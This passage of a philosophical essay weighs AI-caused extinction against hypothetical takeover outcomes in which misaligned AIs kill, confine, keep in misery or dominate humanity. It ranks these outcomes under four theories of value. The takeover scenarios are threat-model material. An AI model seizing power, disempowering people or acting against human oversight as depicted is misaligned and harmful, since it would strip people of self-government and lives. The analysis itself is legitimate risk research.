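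Other people leave the same question open. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that some people who estimate the probability of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" and added that "most people could die". Either of these harms could happen without the other.

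### Benthall's objection

Benthall, who develops software for modelling large groups of interacting agents, breaks risk into three parts:

*R* = *H* × *E* × *V*

*H* is the probability of a hazard, *E* (exposure) is the value of what people could lose, and *V* (vulnerability) is how far the hazard would damage it. For extinction, the exposure is all human life from the disaster until the Sun burns out. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton was talking about AIs dominating people when he told the BBC that anyone who wants to know what it is like not to be the most intelligent species should ask a chicken. Benthall calls that domination a different exposure.

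Benthall also objects that in many extinction scenarios the direct hazard is a virus or a nuclear weapon, and AI only makes it cheaper or more likely. He supports AI regulation, but thinks people who fear these scenarios should be equally alarmed about weak public health institutions and nuclear arsenals. He would rather hear from social scientists about domination. They could study how earlier attempts fared, what the AIs would cost to run, and whether people could sabotage the AIs' supplies of energy and parts.

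His objection about viruses is strong when a human terrorist uses AI as a tool. It is weaker for an AI takeover, because an AI that wanted people out of the way could look for another weapon if the first one failed.

His formula also shows why the phrase "similarly bad" matters. Suppose that extinction has a probability of 2% and permanent confinement 10%, and that *V* is 1 for both. Confinement is then the larger risk if its exposure is more than a fifth of extinction's. To judge whether it is, we have to decide what people lose in each case, and there are at least four ways to do that.

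### Four ways to value the loss

On the *potential view*, which comes from Bostrom and Ord, the loss is everything humanity could have become. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) gives the example of a misaligned superintelligence that disempowers humanity and creates a nearly worthless future, but conserves *Homo sapiens* as people have conserved giant pandas. On this view, the outcome would be an existential catastrophe even though the species would be safe.

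On the *present-people view*, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for people who exist now or will exist whatever happens. The philosopher Jan Narveson defended a version of this view. On this view, extinction caused by AI would be terrible because eight billion people would die early, perhaps in fear and pain, but the absence of later generations would harm nobody. It also implies that nothing bad would happen if humanity ended because everyone freely chose not to have children.

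On the *total-welfare view*, the value of a future is its total happiness minus its total suffering. Extinction adds neither, so a future with more suffering than happiness is worse than extinction. *Against Maxipok*, a summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, argues that there may be a limit to how good a future can be but almost certainly none to how bad it can be, since it always seems possible to add more awful things.

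On the *self-government view*, people who no longer control their own affairs lose something that comfort cannot replace. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, describes one form of disempowerment as people struggling to understand the world and meaningfully shape what happens in it. He also points out that AIs could gain vast power without people losing theirs, so anyone who predicts disempowerment has to argue both that AIs will gain power and that people will lose it.

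### The same four outcomes under each view

Suppose that eight billion people are alive and that one of these things happens:

- Extinction: AIs kill everyone within a week.
- Comfortable confinement: AIs keep eight billion people on Earth in good health and comfort for as long as the planet is habitable, but people never again decide anything important.
- Lasting misery: AIs keep the same number of people alive for the same time, in lives so bad that death would be better.
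- Recoverable dependence: people come to rely on AI for food, power and medicine. The systems fail, 100 million people die, and the survivors rebuild within 20 years.

In the first three cases, the AIs have no feelings and use the rest of space for something worthless. In the table, 1 is the worst outcome, and an equals sign marks a tie.

| Outcome | Potential | Present people | Total welfare | Self-government |
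|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1= | 2 | 2 | 2= |
| Comfortable confinement | 1= | 4 | 3 | 2= |
| Lasting misery | 1= | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recoverable dependence | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Lasting misery is the worst outcome or tied for worst on every view, and recoverable dependence is always less bad than extinction. The ranking of comfortable confinement varies the most. On the potential view, it is as bad as extinction because nearly all of the future is lost in both cases, and it is worse than recoverable dependence, which leaves later generations free. On the present-people view, it is the least bad of the four because nobody dies and everyone is comfortable, whereas recoverable dependence kills 100 million people.

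Two of the ties depend on the details of each view. Someone who holds the potential view and accepts that a future can have negative value would rank misery alone as the worst outcome. On the self-government view, confinement ties with extinction because both end self-government for good. A stricter version of that view makes confinement worse, because every new generation grows up under domination, while extinction leaves nobody to dominate. A milder version makes extinction worse, because the people who die lose everything else too.

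### How far apart the outcomes are

A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the outcomes are. If the population stays at about 8 billion, people live for a century each and the Earth stays habitable for a billion years, comfortable confinement would contain 80 million billion lives, ten million times as many as now. On the total-welfare view, that is far better than extinction. But *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, points out that a galaxy full of flourishing could be billions of times more valuable than a future confined to one solar system. The confined future would then have lost more than 99.9999999% of the possible value. Whether it is "similarly bad" to extinction therefore depends on whether one measures the value it contains or the value it lacks compared with the best future.

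Critical-level views, a variant of the total-welfare view, can reverse the order. On these views, a life adds value only if its welfare exceeds some positive threshold, and a life below the threshold subtracts from the total. If the threshold is 4 and a pleasant but rather empty confined life scores 3, each such life counts as −1, and eighty million billion of them would be far worse than extinction.

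The comparison also depends on the weight given to suffering. MacAskill tentatively estimates that suffering should count for about 4 to 10 times as much as happiness. If it counts for 5 times as much, and good and bad lives are equally intense, a future is worse than extinction when more than one life in six is miserable. If suffering and happiness count equally, the threshold is one in two.

One commenter under *Against Maxipok* argues that a future of vast misery is unlikely unless somebody creates it as a threat, because beings who found life worse than death would end it if they could. To cause such misery, the AIs in the example would have to keep people alive against their will or build minds that could not choose to die.

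### Whether the death toll should change priorities

Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill about half of all people, but in his notes for Redwood Research he doubts that readers should act very differently if they estimate 25% or 90% instead, or if they put the chance of extinction at 10% or at 90%. He argues that people would lose control in every case, and the AIs would probably make much worse use of the resources in space. He limits the claim to "typical worldviews".

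On the potential view he is right, because the lives of eight billion people are a tiny part of what a takeover would destroy. On the present-people view he is wrong, as a simple comparison shows. Suppose that a government can pay for one of two programmes. The first lowers the chance of a takeover by one percentage point, and the second is certain to save 50 million people from disease. The expected number of lives that the first programme saves is

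0.01 × 25% × 8 billion = 20 million

if a takeover would kill a quarter of people, and

0.01 × 90% × 8 billion = 72 million

if it would kill nine tenths. The better choice changes with the death toll, unless the survivors' loss of freedom is bad enough to make up the difference.

People who hold the self-government view can mostly agree with Greenblatt even if they don't care about distant galaxies, since a takeover ends self-government whether it kills a quarter of humanity or nearly all of it. On the total-welfare view, how a takeover compares with extinction depends on what happens to the survivors. Shelters and vaccine stockpiles that helped more people survive a takeover would be valuable if those people then lived well, but could do harm if an AI kept them in misery.

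### A civilisation that survives and falls short

MacAskill argues that humanity could avoid all these disasters and still miss most of what it might have achieved. He multiplies *Surviving*, the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, by *Flourishing*, which is how good the future is if that loss does not occur, as a fraction of the best feasible future. He counts permanent disempowerment as a failure to survive, even if everyone stays alive.

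Suppose that Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, which MacAskill describes as close to his own views. The expected value of the future is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of the value of the best possible future. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Increasing Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing all risk of catastrophe.

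The argument depends on Flourishing being that low. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine a hundred billion happy people, free to live as they like, in a world without war or pollution. They think this society could still lose most of its possible value if, for example, it mistreated digital minds or let whoever arrived first take all the resources in space. They treat the value of the future as a product of many factors, so one bad mistake can eliminate most of it. Several smaller shortfalls can do the same, since five factors at 70% each give 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

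On this view, if the happy society has only 10% of the value of the best future, a gamble with a 20% chance of the best future and an 80% chance of extinction would have an expected value twice that of the happy society. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their view is not intuitively obvious, and they add that it could still be wrong to take such a gamble on other people's behalf.

*Beyond Existential Risk* applies the same reasoning to Bostrom's maxipok rule of thumb, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Suppose that a world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but would lock in an authoritarian order that made the future 5% less valuable. Maxipok favours the world government, even though the expected value of the future is 95% of what it could be with that government and 99% without it.

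A commenter on *Against Maxipok* replies that Bostrom offered only a heuristic, which can be useful without always being right. The commenter also suspects that most harmful lock-ins would destroy more than 90% of the future's value and so already count as existential catastrophes. If so, cases like the 5% loss are rare. MacAskill and Assadi expect intermediate outcomes to be more common, partly because groups with different values may divide up the resources in space. Another commenter objects that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions should last.

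MacAskill thinks the strongest objection is that nobody may know how to improve the long-run future. He claims only that improving it is roughly as high a priority as preventing catastrophe, and has said that his colleagues at Forethought disagree about whether the whole perspective is "totally off-base". Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* draws on the philosopher Karl Popper to make a related criticism, that any ranking of possible futures has to assume what people will discover and come to value, which nobody can know in advance. MacAskill accepts much of this. He thinks people have almost no idea what the best futures look like, and wants to reach a state he calls "viatopia", in which many options remain open and society can work out where to go.

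In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, from April 2026, one reader accepted that the best futures are a narrow target but concluded that people should stop aiming at it. MacAskill and Moorhouse had compared the search for a great future to sailing to an island. The reader would rather improve the ship, so that society keeps getting better even if it never reaches the best future. Moorhouse hoped that both approaches would recommend similar steps, such as preventing a few people from concentrating power. He also warned that a future with a small fraction of the best possible value need not be bleak, since even a world with one hundred-thousandth of that value could still be far happier than the present one.

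### Whether AI successors could carry value

The table assumed that the AIs' own civilisation was worthless. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill points out that AIs would probably go on to build a growing civilisation after disempowering or killing humanity. The takeover is therefore bad in the long term only if that civilisation is worse than one run by people, and he suspects most readers will judge that it is.

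Something might also replace humanity if it died out in some other way. MacAskill gives a better than even chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if most other mammals survived. If none did, he gives about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. That leaves roughly a 25% chance that it stays empty. If the replacements were as good as a human civilisation, preventing extinction would be worth about 75% less than if nothing replaced humanity.

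Moorhouse distinguishes people who want the future to remain recognisably human from those who hope for a "worthy successor", an idea he associates with Dan Faggella. The first group may think a future run by AIs would contain nothing they care about, even if the AIs reflect carefully on morality and do nothing offensive. The second group thinks a great future has to be radically different from the present. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that a society run by AIs could be nearly as good as possible if the AIs found the right moral view and acted on it.

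Misaligned AIs are unlikely to be such successors, because an AI that isn't aiming at a narrow target will probably miss it. Killing eight billion people would also be some evidence that an AI civilisation had bad values. But MacAskill is pessimistic about human futures too, which makes the loss from a takeover smaller. If people would achieve 10% of the value of the best future and the AIs 1%, a takeover loses 9 percentage points, compared with 99 if people were certain to achieve the best future.

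The views also differ on how much AI successors matter. On the total-welfare view, a happy AI counts as much as an equally happy person, so a takeover could even improve the future if AIs can feel anything. On the potential view, how much the successors matter depends on whether they count as humanity's heirs. On the present-people view, the happiness of future AIs does not benefit the people they killed or confined. On the self-government view, people may freely choose to hand over power, but AIs that seize it do not restore people's control by governing themselves well.

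### Whether contented people have been harmed

Whether depending on an AI is bad for someone who likes it may depend on what makes a life go well. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe three accounts of well-being that usually have the same implications for how to help people today, but could have different implications once a civilisation can design minds. On hedonism, only conscious experience matters. On preference-satisfaction views, a life goes well if people get what they want. On objective-list views, things such as knowledge and friendship are also good for people, whether or not they enjoy them.

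The answers depend on why people are content. One person might understand the arrangement and choose to stay despite being free to leave. Another might be content only because the AI has hidden every alternative. A third might have been designed by the AI to approve of the arrangement from birth.

| Account of well-being | Informed and free to leave | Kept in ignorance | Designed to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
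| Hedonism | No harm | No harm | No harm |
| Preference satisfaction | No harm | Harm, if informed preferences are what count | Hard to say, since there were no earlier preferences to frustrate |
| Objective list | Little or none | Harm | Harm, if the person lacks autonomy or knowledge |

The person designed to approve is also a difficult case for the present-people view. That person would not have existed without the AI's design, so it is hard to say the design made them worse off. Rewiring an adult who already had other wishes is different, and Greenblatt's definition of death can cover it.

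On the self-government view, being content does little to make up for being under an AI's control. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. In discussing digital minds that people might own, MacAskill and Moorhouse mention the similar idea that it may be wrong to own a being with moral status even if it enjoys its life and wants to do its work. This idea applies equally to people controlled by an AI.

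Some dependence is harmless. Almost everyone in a rich country needs farmers to survive, but few feel dominated by them, because people can switch suppliers and the law protects them if a supplier cheats. People who depended on one AI would have neither protection if it controlled the alternatives and the courts.

Contentment can also make dependence harder to escape, because people who like an arrangement have little reason to practise living without it. Even if only pleasure and suffering matter, as hedonism holds, this dependence counts against the arrangement from the start, because people would suffer if the AI failed or changed its behaviour.
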